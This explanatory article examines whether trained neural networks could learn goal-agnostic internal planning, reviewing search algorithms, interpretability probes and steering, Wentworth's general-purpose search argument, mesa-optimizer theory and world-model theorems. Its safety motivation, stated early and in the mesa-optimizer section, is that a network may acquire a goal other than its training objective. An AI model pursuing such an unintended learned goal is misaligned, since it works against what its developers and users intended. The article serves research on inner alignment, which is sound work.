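# How a trained neural network could implement goal-agnostic planning internally

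## Planning, search and what can happen inside a network

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a process that takes a situation and a goal and returns a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. A planner is goal-agnostic if it accepts any goal from a broad class. For example, a satellite navigation program can find a route to the airport or to the dentist with the same road map, because the destination is an input.

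Programmers normally write planners as explicit search programs. With a neural network, a training procedure instead adjusts a large collection of numbers until the outputs are good, and nobody writes down the steps that turn input into output. A 2022 proposal for general-purpose search suggested that those numbers might still come to contain a goal-agnostic planner. This possibility is of interest partly because of AI safety. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) raises the worry that a network which pursues goals through internal reasoning may have acquired a goal different from the training objective. If its planning is also goal-agnostic, it will work as well for that goal as for the intended one.

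Whether a network plans is a separate question from whether its planning can serve goals other than those it was trained on. A yes to either leaves the other open, as a small example will show.

### The planning problem

*Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) describes a planning problem as having five components: a finite set of states *S*, an initial state *s*₀, a set of goal states *S*_G, a set of actions *A*, and a transition function δ that gives the next state for each state and applicable action. A plan is a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ that leads from *s*₀ to a state in *S*_G. In the simplest ("classical") setting, the planner has complete information about the state, each action has exactly one outcome, and only actions change the world.

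The planner's signature is then (*s*₀, *S*_G) → (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), meaning that it takes a state and a goal and returns a plan. The transition function is not an input because it stays the same from one goal to the next. It is the planner's world model, its information about which states follow from which actions.

A map has 25 squares, with columns A to E and rows 1 to 5. An agent can move one square up, down, left or right. A wall separates column C from column D, with a single gap in row 5.

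```
     A  B  C     D  E
1    .  .  .  |  .  .
2    .  .  .  |  .  .
3    .  .  .  |  .  .
4    .  .  .  |  .  .
5    .  .  .     .  .
```

The states are the squares, and any square can be a goal. The shortest plan from A1 to E1 has 12 moves, because the agent has to go down to the gap and back up on the other side. The shortest plan from C1 to D1 has nine moves, even though the squares are next to each other, because the wall runs between them.

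A policy is a rule that gives the next action for each state. On the map, a policy for the single goal E1 consists of 24 arrows, one on every square except E1. The policy doesn't take the goal as an input, because the arrows already lead to E1. If the goal changes to A5, every arrow to the right of the wall points the wrong way.

The remedy is to make the goal an input. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), a paper on reinforcement learning (training by reward), such a goal-conditioned policy has the form π: *S* × *G* → *A*, where *G* is the space of possible goals. The value function, which estimates how well things will go from a given state or after a given action, also takes the goal as an input. A goal-conditioned policy returns one action, while a planner returns a whole sequence. Given the transition function, one can build a sequence from the policy by repeatedly applying it and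 computing the next state, recording each action until the goal is reached. The signature of a policy or planner doesn't specify how it produces its answer, which could be by search or by lookup.

### Three ways to find a route

Breadth-first search starts at the initial state and checks every state one action away, then every state two actions away, and so on until it reaches the goal. It records the states it has reached so that it doesn't repeat them. When only the number of actions matters, the first route it finds is a shortest one. But the search can be wasteful. A search from A1 to E1 goes through the whole map before it reaches E1, because all 24 other squares are closer to A1.

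Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced A*, a search that uses knowledge about the problem to choose where to look first. A* gives each state *n* that it has reached a score

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

where *g*(*n*) is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to *n*, and *h*(*n*) is an estimate of the cost still to come. It then expands the state with the lowest score, meaning that it generates that state's successors and scores them in turn, and it stops when the state with the lowest score is a goal. The estimate *h* is a heuristic. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that if *h* never exceeds the true remaining cost, A* finds a cheapest route. Their example was road travel between cities, with the airline distance as the estimate.

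A simple case of problem relaxation on the grid is to count the rows and columns between two squares and ignore the wall. From A5 to E5 this estimate is exactly right, and A* expands four squares (A5, B5, C5 and D5) before it selects the goal. A breadth-first search would first go through the ten squares within three moves of A5. From A1 to E1 the estimate is 4, but the true distance is 12. A* then has to expand every square in the top four rows on the left before it goes through the gap, and even with lucky tie-breaking it expands 18 squares. How much A* saves therefore depends almost entirely on the quality of the heuristic.

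Dynamic programming works on all the states at once. It solves each subproblem once and reuses the answer. For a fixed goal, write *V*(*s*) for the number of moves from *s* to the goal. Then *V* is 0 at the goal, and everywhere else

*V*(*s*) = 1 + min *V*(*s*′),

where the minimum runs over the squares *s*′ that one move can reach. One starts with 0 at the goal and infinity elsewhere, and applies the rule to every square again and again. For the goal E1, the first sweep gives the right number to D1 and E2, and the twelfth gives it to A1. The finished numbers are a value function (here a smaller number is better), and stepping always to the neighbour with the lowest number is an optimal policy. A new goal calls for a new set of numbers, though the map behind them has not changed.

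### Storing answers or working them out

Another option is to work out every answer in advance, which removes the need to search at run time. A complete table for the map has one entry for each ordered pair of different squares, 25 × 24 = 600 in all, and each entry gives the first move of a shortest route. The table is equivalent to 25 single-goal policies, one for each square. To get from A1 to E1, one looks up the entry for that pair, makes the move, then looks up the entry for the new square and E1, repeating until E1 is reached.

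At the other extreme, a pure search stores only the map, here the 36 open borders between neighbouring squares, and does all its computation after it is given a goal.

The table gives the right move for every goal on the map without examining any future states at run time. A breadth-first search with the destination E1 hard-coded into it examines many future states but is useless for any other goal. These two extremes show that whether a network searches and how many goals it can handle are separate questions, so each needs its own evidence.

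Tables grow quickly with the size of the map, and a grid of 100 by 100 squares already needs just under 100 million entries. Bast, Delling and colleagues (2015), in *Route Planning in Transportation Networks*, call it prohibitive to store the first step of every shortest path explicitly on large networks. Regularities in the map can make the table smaller. From D3, the first move to any of the 15 squares left of the wall is down, so one entry can replace 15. Botea (2011), in *Ultra-Fast Optimal Pathfinding without Runtime Search*, compressed the tables for maps from the video game Baldur's Gate and reduced the memory they needed by up to two orders of magnitude. Finding a path then required no search, and for some groups of paths it was on average 700 times faster than A*.

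Most practical methods store something and compute the rest. Bast and colleagues describe one that picks a few landmarks and stores the distance from each landmark to every point on the map. Suppose A1 is a landmark, 11 moves from D1 and 2 from C1. The route from C1 to D1 must then take at least 11 − 2 = 9 moves, which is the true distance. Counting rows and columns would have given 1. The 25 distances stored for A1 account for the wall's effect on this pair of squares. The landmark estimate is less accurate for other pairs, such as C1 and A5, where it gives a minimum of only 2 moves and the true distance is 6. A search can use the larger of the landmark estimate and the row-and-column count.

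Bast and colleagues found no single best method in their survey, because the methods trade preparation time, storage and query time against one another. On continent-sized road networks, the fastest methods answer a query in a few hundred nanoseconds, after preparation that can take hours. A trained network can be described in the same terms, with training as the preparation and running the network as the query. The proposed mechanisms for planning inside networks all fall somewhere between storing every answer in a table and searching from scratch for each query.

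Neither extreme is workable for problems more complex than a small map. Aiello and Georgievski give a freight example with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, in which there are 45 million possible actions just for loading a container onto a truck. A world described by 30 yes-or-no facts has 2³⁰ states, about a billion, and a table of all pairs of states would need about 10¹⁸ entries. Search is also hard in general. Deciding whether a classical planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the problem. As Aiello and Georgievski stress, this is a worst-case result, and it may be a very poor guide to the difficulty of the problems that actually arise in a given field. Any planner that copes with large problems does so by exploiting structure in them.

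### Weights, activations and depth

A neural network consists of layers that do simple arithmetic. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them according to its weights, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the result on. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the intermediate numbers the network recomputes for each input. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

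Only the weights carry over from one problem to the next, so anything like a table of solutions would have to be in the weights. The intermediate results of a search, such as the list of squares it has reached or the route it is extending, would have to be in the activations.

A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly and feeds its activations back in as input, so it can take more steps on a problem without having more weights. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network runs its three layers three times per move, which makes nine layers of computation in sequence, and carries its activations over to the next move.

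A transformer, the design behind most current language models, has a fixed number of layers, each usually with its own weights. It represents its input as a series of positions, such as the words of a text or the squares of a board, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Each layer adds its results to that list, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions, using the contents of the residual stream to compute how much each position draws from every other. A second component then processes each position separately.

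The number of layers limits search because the steps of a search depend on one another. A layer can run thousands of operations in parallel, but an operation that needs another's result must happen in a later layer. In its original form, A* expands one state at a time, and each choice depends on the scores from the previous expansion. At one expansion per layer, finding the route from A1 to E1 would take at least 18 layers. Dynamic programming suits a network better because every square can update at once. If each layer carries out one sweep, A1 has its correct value after 12 layers. The same kind of network with only eight layers would get the squares nearer the goal right but would have no useful value for A1.

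The limit applies to chains of steps that each depend on the one before, and distance on the map is only one way to produce them. Attention can carry information from E1 to A1 in a single layer. Some algorithms also make better use of the depth. If a network holds all routes of up to one move, it can join pairs of them to get all routes of up to two moves, then four, eight and sixteen, so four rounds of joining cover the whole map. This requires the network to keep track of every pair of squares, and by then its activations hold something close to the complete table. A network could instead test every sequence of 12 moves in parallel, but with four possible moves at each step, there are almost 17 million sequences.

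A fixed network can therefore partly replace depth with width or stored knowledge, but it cannot run an open-ended search within one forward pass. A recurrent network can run for more steps. A language model can also get around this limit because it generates text one token at a time, and each forward pass takes the output of earlier passes as input.

### How researchers look inside

Behaviour alone rarely shows which of these mechanisms a network uses, because a good enough table produces the same moves as a good enough search. Researchers therefore examine the network's activations.

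The most common tool is the probe, a small model trained to extract one particular fact from the activations. Suppose a network moves an agent around the map. A researcher records its activations on many routes, notes whether the agent later passes through the gap on each one, and trains a probe to predict this from the activations alone. Researchers usually use a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, because a more powerful probe might compute the answer itself.

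A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. The current square and the goal are inputs to the network, and together they largely determine the route. A probe with enough capacity could therefore learn the map during its own training and derive the route from the two squares, even if the network never represented a route. Activations can also carry information that has no effect on the output. Testing the probe on cases absent from its training helps, as does training the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained network for comparison. But whether the network uses the information is a causal question, and answering it requires intervening in the network's computation.

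In ablation, the crudest form of interference, the researcher sets some activations to zero, or to their average value, and sees which abilities suffer. If the agent still moves well but no longer finds the gap, those activations had something to do with routes across the wall. The method can mislead, because changing the activations may make the network fail for reasons unrelated to what they normally do.

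Activation patching is more precise. The researcher runs the network twice from the same square, for example from D3 with the goal D1 and then with the goal D5, and copies selected activations from the second run into the first. Without this change, the first run would produce a move up. If it now produces a move down, the copied activations carry information about the goal that the network uses to choose its move. The researcher can trace where this information travels in the network by repeating the test for different layers and positions.

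In steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations so as to bring about a chosen behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues took the direction from their probes. If *h* is the list of activations and *p* the weights of a linear probe, the probe's reading is the weighted sum *p*·*h*. They looked for the smallest change to *h* that would raise this reading to a target α, which gives

*h*′ = *h* + (*p* / ‖*p*‖²) · max(0, α − *p*·*h*).

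The edit does nothing when the reading is already high enough. The size of the edit mattered, since adding a fixed multiple of *p* each time made the network choose random actions. That result could easily have been mistaken for proof that the direction was unimportant.

Most of their probes predicted the network's future behaviour quite well. They single out the probe that reads the directions in which the boxes will travel, because it has a strong effect on the network's moves. Such a result shows that the network holds a plan and acts on it, but the plan could have come from a search, from stored solutions or from some mixture of the two. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise call their probe experiments conclusive evidence for a plan but "very little evidence in favor of *search*".

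## The proposal, and whether training would produce such a planner

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed general-purpose search in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022). He began with the example of a colleague whose tasks over two years had included building a prototype office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and coming up with April Fools' jokes. The colleague had done most of these tasks only once, but had still done a decent job. Wentworth wanted to know how people plan for such varied goals, and whether a trained network might come to do the same.

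### A goal goes in, a plan comes out

Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. This makes it a goal-agnostic planner. It doesn't have to solve every possible problem, which would be computationally infeasible. It also doesn't include gathering information or carrying out the plan, which are separate parts of problem-solving.

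Wentworth wrote the post because many people he talked to had a narrower idea of search. They pictured a planner that generates candidate plans, throws out the bad ones and repeats, which he calls "babble and prune". They saw that this is inefficient and concluded that training wouldn't produce it. Wentworth agrees that it is inefficient, but he thinks people mostly don't plan this way.

His example is a trip to the grocery store. There are a dozen stores around town, so the choice of store can wait. The calendar is nearly full, so the planner first looks for a free slot and then picks a store close to where they will be then. Frozen food has to go straight home, which favours a slot towards the end of the day. Each step deals with one constraint and rules out a large share of the possible plans. The planner never lists complete trips and compares them.

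Suppose the week has 50 time slots, three of them free, and there are 12 stores. Someone who generated whole plans would have to go through 600 combinations of slot and store, 564 of which would clash with the calendar. Choosing the slot first takes 50 checks of the calendar, three checks for the frozen food and a comparison of 12 stores, or 65 steps in total.

Wentworth argues that even A* has little in common with babble and prune. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it finds routes to places in between, such as Sacramento or Portland, and uses a heuristic to decide which to explore, rather than producing complete routes and evaluating them. Reaching each of these places is itself a route-finding problem, so a planner can call itself with Sacramento as the goal instead of Seattle. On the 25-square map, the trip from A1 to E1 splits into A1 to C5 (six moves), C5 to D5 (one move through the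 gap) and D5 to E1 (five moves). A planner that accepts any square as its goal can solve all three parts, but one with E1 built in can solve only the last. Wentworth calls a process retargetable if it can be given a new goal in this way.

### Why training might favour it

The argument that training would produce such a process has three premises. First, varied tasks reward general methods. Second, training favours compact solutions, and therefore a few general components over many specialised ones. Third, breaking a problem into subproblems is so often useful that a single search that accepts any goal is more useful than a search with one goal built in. Wentworth adds the conditions that the training environment varies enough and that the network's architecture can express such a process.

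He takes the compactness premise from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search. Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. They call a trained network a mesa-optimizer if it is an optimizer too.

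Hubinger and colleagues describe a mesa-optimizer as a compressed version of the policy it carries out. Suppose a network is trained on a single long, complicated maze, which it receives as input. A program that finds a path through any maze would be shorter than a list of every turn in this one. If training favours short descriptions, it might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it has seen only one.

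In this example the maze is in the input, so the search program doesn't need to store a map. A network that always works on the same map, and doesn't receive it as input, has to store it. For a grid of 100 by 100 squares, the map takes 19,800 bits, one for each border between neighbouring squares. A policy for a single goal needs 9,999 arrows at two bits each, or 19,998 bits, so storing the map instead saves almost no space, and the search program takes up space as well. If every square can be the goal, the arrows take about 200 million bits, while the map still takes 19,800. Both counts leave out any further compression, but they show why the case for search on a fixed map depends on having many goals.

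Hubinger and colleagues also have a toy model of why varied tasks matter. Training has a budget of *P* bits of optimization power, where one bit is enough to cut the set of candidate policies in half. It spends *f*(*x*) of this on building a network that can apply *x* bits of its own to whatever task it faces. The rest goes into tuning the network's behaviour directly, and training has to spread it over *N* tasks that each require a completely different policy. Each task then gets

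(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits, and Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the *x* that makes this total largest. Take *P* = 10,000 and, purely for illustration, *f*(*x*) = *x*². With 10 tasks the best *x* is 5, and the network's own search supplies 5 of the 1,002.5 bits for each task. With 100 tasks it supplies 50 of 125. From 200 tasks upwards, the whole budget goes into building the search.

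Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable assumptions. The least realistic one is probably that the tasks have nothing in common, because a rule that works in one maze often helps in the next.

The model also doesn't include a goal that can change. Training on a thousand mazes where the goal is always the exit rewards a network for searching, but not for being able to search for anything else. A mesa-optimizer needs only one objective, so Hubinger and colleagues' argument could be right even if the resulting planner is not goal-agnostic. Wentworth needs the goals themselves to vary, or his premise about recursion, to conclude that a network that searches would also accept any goal.

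### Whether new situations call for search

Thane Ruthenis, in a comment on Wentworth's post, pointed to a more direct pressure towards generality. Agents in the real world often face new situations, so they can't have memorised the right response. If failure is fatal, only agents with more general methods survive. Ruthenis sees something similar in current machine learning, where training avoids repeating examples. This pressure would exist even if training had no preference for compact solutions. Wentworth agreed that he had overlooked this point and called it very important.

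New situations rule out plain memorisation, but a general method need not be a search. On the 25-square map, a network could follow a simple rule: if the goal is on the same side of the wall, reduce the difference in rows or columns; if not, head for the gap in the same way and cross. This rule gives a shortest route for all 600 pairs of start and goal squares, including any that never came up in training, without examining any future states. It fails only if the gap moves. Training would have to include many different arrangements of walls before search had a clear advantage over rules like this one.

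For tasks more complicated than mazes, it is harder to say how much a system can do with rules alone. *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a dialogue about advanced AI, describes a spectrum from replaying a memorised sequence of actions to choosing each action on the spot by working backwards from the desired outcome. One participant expects any AI that can do original research to be close to the planning end, because research involves noticing that some knowledge is missing, obtaining it and planning with it, and the AI would have practised this in thousands of contexts. The other thinks that systems become more capable mainly by storing more kinds of useful computation. For example, a chess program with good learned evaluations plays much better than one with crude evaluations and the same tree search. The second participant also doubts that a system has to be equally general in every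 domain. It might look ahead in chess but only repeat jokes it has heard.

The chess comparison is a good reason not to assume that better performance comes from more search. It doesn't show that stored computation would be enough for research, and neither participant has experiments that settle whether it would be.

### Short programs and small weights

In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, which appeared shortly before Wentworth's post, Ivan Vendrov (2022) objects to the compactness premise. He defines search as evaluating a number of candidates and then returning the best one. He argues that search is compact only by a measure that ignores running time, such as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes something. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. Bogosort is probably the shortest sorting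 program, but it is uselessly slow.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. The network's size is fixed in advance. Vendrov gives the example of a network with at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Within those limits, a search uses steps and memory that a better set of rules could have used. Vendrov allows for exceptions in domains with few regularities, such as randomised mazes, where search may need little or no extra computation or memory.

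Hubinger and colleagues had already expected a penalty on description length to favour mesa-optimizers and a penalty on running time to disfavour them. They also noted that developers often use far more computation to train a network than to run it, which makes it more efficient to do most of the computation during training.

Wentworth has a different reason for thinking that training favours compactness. When a solution depends on fewer weights, more of the other weights can take any value without spoiling it, so training has more ways to reach it. Suppose a network has 100 weights with ten possible values each. A solution that fixes 20 of them can be implemented by 10⁸⁰ settings of the weights, compared with 10⁷⁰ for a solution that fixes 30.

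Vendrov doubts that this is why large networks generalise. He says the usual explanation is that training with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each update, finds solutions with a small norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). A small norm isn't the same as a short description. He also asks why, if compact solutions are so strongly favoured, nobody can shrink a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to a tenth or a hundredth of its size. He estimates that performance drops sharply when such a model is shrunk by more than a factor of about two.

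Lucius Bushnaq replied in the comments on Wentworth's post that a small norm and a short description may be roughly equivalent. A good solution sits in a region of weight settings that work almost as well. In networks with more weights than they need, Bushnaq argued, this region is wider when the network computes fewer independent features and when those features are smaller. A penalty on large weights should limit how much information the parts of the network exchange, which would tend to leave fewer independent features. He wasn't sure that the result was exactly Kolmogorov complexity, and he had not yet formalised the step about information. On GPT-3, he said a solution is already very broad if moving the weights along half of the directions in weight space makes no difference, and that these directions don't have to line up with individual weights that one could delete. Vendrov said a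 rough equivalence would definitely be a crux for him.

There is now a proof of such an equivalence for one class of networks. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers looped transformers, which apply the same weights over and over and have a memory that grows as they run. Each weight is a multiple of some fixed step δ. If *K*(*f*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of a function *f*, and θ the list of weights of a network that computes it, then

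min ‖θ‖² / δ² ~ *K*(*f*) / log₂ *K*(*f*),

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as *K*(*f*) grows. For a function whose shortest program has a million bits, the right-hand side is about 50,000.

The proof works in both directions. Every non-zero weight adds at least 1 to the left-hand side, and a program that simulates the network needs roughly a logarithmic number of bits to record the position of each non-zero weight. A network with a small norm therefore has a short description. Conversely, one can write any program into the pattern of zero and non-zero weights and let the rest of the network run it.

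This makes Vendrov's distinction between norm and length much less important for looped networks, but Musat's theorem is about the smallest norm that any suitable network can have, and training may never find that network. Musat's partial results for randomly drawn weights showed no matching preference for short programs, which counts against the argument from the number of ways to implement a solution. His networks can also loop any number of times, so a slow brute-force program still counts as simple, and Vendrov's point about the computing budget still stands. For networks without loops, Musat refers to a 2025 result by Jacot that ties the norm to the size of a circuit. A circuit can't run the same component twice, so it needs more components for every additional step of a search.

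Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, returned to the number of ways to implement a solution. He measures a function's complexity by the share of all weight settings that give nearly the same outputs, so a function with a share of 1/1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits. He then considers an idealised learner that starts with all settings equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule. Its total prediction error is at most that of any function the network can implement, plus that function's complexity and a small tolerance for each example. The bound holds even when new inputs differ from the training data. Deriving Wentworth's premise from this bound would also require showing that short programs have low complexity in this sense. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for some architectures, and he has not managed to prove it for transformers that write out intermediate steps.

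### Whether recursion rewards a goal input

In his comment on Wentworth's post, Vendrov accepted that recursion strengthens the case for something like A*, but only in recurrent networks. A recurrent network can store one copy of a search and rerun it for each subproblem. In a transformer with separate weights for each layer, a search that calls itself three levels deep would need three copies, one after another. Subproblems that don't depend on each other can share a layer, because the same weights process every position. The objection matters most within a single forward pass, since Musat counts writing out intermediate steps as a form of looping.

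Recursion also doesn't always involve a change of goal. When dynamic programming fills in the map, every number measures the distance to the same goal. A network could learn to do this and solve thousands of subproblems without ever needing to accept a different goal. Wentworth's premise fits planners that choose subgoals and aim for them in turn, as when a planner heading for Seattle aims for Sacramento first. Even these planners only need to handle the kinds of subgoal that come up. A route planner, for example, gains nothing from being able to accept "visit every square in column B" as a goal.

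Vendrov nevertheless wrote that the post had moved him substantially towards expecting A*-like algorithms inside networks. He was impressed that there are general ways to generate heuristics, such as problem relaxation.

### What counts as search

Oliver Sourbut, also in the comments, thought the definition of general-purpose search slightly too broad. He keeps "search" for processes that propose options and then evaluate them. Fitting a line to data by least squares, for example, has an exact solution that can be computed by inverting a matrix, so the method returns the best answer without considering alternatives. Sourbut would call it a powerful heuristic instead. He adds that a skilled reasoner may propose a single option, judge it good enough and stop.

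Vendrov made a similar complaint about Gauss–Jordan elimination, a procedure for solving systems of equations. Another commenter said the definition seemed to include lookup tables too. Wentworth answered that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. But the 600-entry table and the rule about the gap both cover every goal on the 25-square map. Like any signature, the definition doesn't specify the mechanism. One commenter suggested "general-purpose planning" as a better name, but Wentworth wanted people to think of A* and breadth-first search.

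Sourbut's objection therefore narrows the argument's conclusion without refuting it. If training favours general and compact planners, large tables should be rare, but trained networks won't necessarily use look-ahead, because a compact rule can be just as general over the goals that matter.

Leon Lang raised a problem with the grocery example. Someone has to find the open stores, and a computer does this by checking each entry in a database. Lang suspects that solving a subproblem usually involves trial and error after all, unless an answer is already in memory. Wentworth replied that trial and error is fine for a subproblem with few dimensions, but scales extremely badly as the number of dimensions grows or, more precisely, as solutions fill a smaller fraction of the space. With ten choices, ten options for each, and only one combination that works, trying whole combinations could take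 ten billion attempts. If each choice can be settled separately, 100 attempts are enough. Wentworth thinks most of the work is in reducing a large problem to small ones.

This answers the worry about efficiency well, but it makes the reduction the difficult part. The ten choices are easy only if something has already determined that they can be made separately. Lang noticed a related gap in the advice to relax a problem, which assumes some idea of which constraints are sensible to drop.

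### What would follow if the premises held

If all three premises held, training on sufficiently varied tasks would tend to produce a compact planner that takes its goal as an input and uses the same machinery for subgoals. Wentworth thinks such a network might improve suddenly once it had learned general-purpose search, especially if it had already learned many general heuristics.

Even if this tendency exists, gradient descent might not follow it in a given case. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training changes a network through small improvements. It can reach a search algorithm only if performance rises more or less steadily along the way. A large part of the algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance, so training could settle on a set of rules instead, even if a search would have been more compact.

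The argument also leaves the mechanism almost entirely open. A network that fits Wentworth's description could examine many future states or none. It could store most of its answers in the weights or compute them for each problem, in one forward pass or many. It would need some information about which states follow from which actions, but this could be an explicit map or be implicit in rules that work only on that map. Its goal specification could be a separate set of activations that can be swapped for another, or it could be so mixed up with everything else that new goals can be given only through the network's ordinary input.

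## Separating knowledge of the environment from the goal

An ordinary search program stores the map and the destination in separate variables, and a programmer can change one without changing the other. A trained network has no labelled variables, so researchers have to find out whether it contains both kinds of information and whether they can change only the goal.

The strongest results about knowledge of the environment are mathematical proofs that an agent must have learned how its environment works if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals there. The evidence about the goal comes from experiments in which researchers tried to find it in a network's activations or weights and replace it.

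### Reading the environment off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if an agent is good at a wide range of goals in an environment, an observer can reconstruct how that environment behaves from the agent's choices. They treat the agent as a goal-conditioned policy and assume nothing about its architecture or training.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The environment's rules don't change over time, but the outcome of an action can be random. The world model is therefore a set of transition probabilities, where *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. On the map so far, all of these probabilities are 0 or 1. Now suppose the gap between C5 and D5 has a faulty turnstile, so that moving right from C5 takes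 the agent to D5 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it in C5.

The simplest goals are conditions on the state or the action that must be met now, at the next step or eventually. These can be chained together, and the depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its chain. For example, "Reach A5, then E1, then C3" has depth 3. If a goal joins several chains with "or", its depth is that of the longest chain.

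The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal up to depth *n*, it must satisfy

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best policy succeeds).

If the best policy achieves a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 has to achieve it with probability at least 0.6.

Now suppose an observer wants to know how reliable the turnstile is, but can only set goals for the agent and watch its first move. The agent is on B3. The observer gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

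- move right first, then go to C5 and try the turnstile ten times, getting through at most *k* times;
- move left first, then do the same, getting through more than *k* times.

The agent's first move commits it to one of the two options. The agent can't influence the turnstile, so it should pick the option with the better odds. The observer repeats the question for each *k* from 0 to 10 and notes the value at which the answer switches from left to right.

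| *k* | Chance of at most *k* | Chance of more than *k* | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | left |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | left |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | right |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | right |

An optimal agent first moves right at *k* = 7. The observer divides this switch point, *k**, by the number of trials and gets 0.7. The exact match with the true probability is partly luck, because a turnstile with a probability of 0.73 would have led to the same switch point.

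An imperfect agent gives a less precise estimate. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may choose the worse option as long as that option's odds are at least half those of the better one. It can therefore choose either option at *k* = 6 and *k* = 7, but must choose the better one at 5 and 8. The switch then comes at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate is between 0.6 and 0.8.

Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate *P̂* always satisfies

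|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Ten trials give a depth of 21, with one sub-goal for the first move and two for each trial (trying the turnstile and getting the required outcome). The error bound for the turnstile is 0.14 for an optimal agent and 0.20 for one with a failure rate of 0.5. With 1,000 trials, it falls to 0.02 even at that failure rate. An agent can therefore fail often and still reveal an accurate world model, provided its failure rate does not rise over long chains of sub-goals. When the failure rate δ is small and the depth *n* is large, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to δ/√*n* plus a term in 1/*n*.

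The observer can repeat the procedure for every transition and so recover the whole world model from the known policy and goals. This complements planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from a policy and a world model.

The procedure can miss rare events. If the turnstile let the agent through less than about 6.7 per cent of the time, an optimal agent would move right for every *k*, and the estimate would be 0. An agent can therefore act optimally on ten-trial goals even if it treats a 5 per cent chance as impossible.

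### Why one-step goals reveal nothing

At depth 1, the bound divides by zero, so it places no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues proved that even a better argument couldn't give a limit for goals that the agent must achieve at the very next step.

Suppose the agent is on C5 and has to be on D5 at the next step. It should move right whether the turnstile works 70 per cent of the time or 10 per cent, because no other move can get it there. Its choice depends only on how the actions compare with one another, whereas with longer goals it depends on how the outcomes of one action compare with a number that the observer can vary. The proof uses an extreme case in which every action has the same chances of leading to each state. Any choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1 for a given transition.

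The 600-entry table for the map can handle goals of the form "eventually reach E1", which also have depth 1. It still works with the turnstile in place, because an agent that keeps pushing will eventually get through. The table doesn't need to include how often the turnstile works. The theorem therefore requires much more of an agent than the ability to reach any square. The agent has to handle chains of sub-goals and weigh alternatives, although the proof uses only a small family of such goals for each transition.

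### Random choices, hidden states and partial competence

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation and can see the full state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that an agent can't avoid their result by choosing randomly if its failure rate is below one half, even though an agent that tosses a coin between the two options reveals nothing about the turnstile.

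The two options' chances of success add up to 1, so choosing between them by coin toss succeeds half the time. That is at least half as good as the best policy, so an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 can do this. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must choose the better option more than half the time whenever that option's chance of success is above about 56 per cent. In the turnstile example, the better option has a 65 per cent chance at *k* = 6 and a 62 per cent chance at *k* = 7, so the agent's more frequent first move still switches at 7. The observer now needs to know how often the agent makes each move, and the error bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*n*.

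Cifuentes also extends the result to environments that the agent can only partly observe, a case Richens and colleagues had left open. A further result reduces how general the agent has to be. Ten trials have 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes, and the either-or goal above covers all of them. Cifuentes shows that goals made up of just two sequences are enough, with an error of order (log *n*)/*n*.

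Another problem is that real agents are good at some things and very bad at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that for any failure rate below 1, a suboptimal policy will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Intuitively, small shortfalls can multiply. An agent that is 99 per cent as good as the best policy at each of 100 independent sub-goals is only 37 per cent as good at the whole chain. This makes it harder to apply the 2025 bound by increasing *n* while keeping δ fixed. However, the proof covers only policies that act on the current state and the goal. Such policies can't keep count of the sub-goals they have achieved, so they are already at a disadvantage on long chains.

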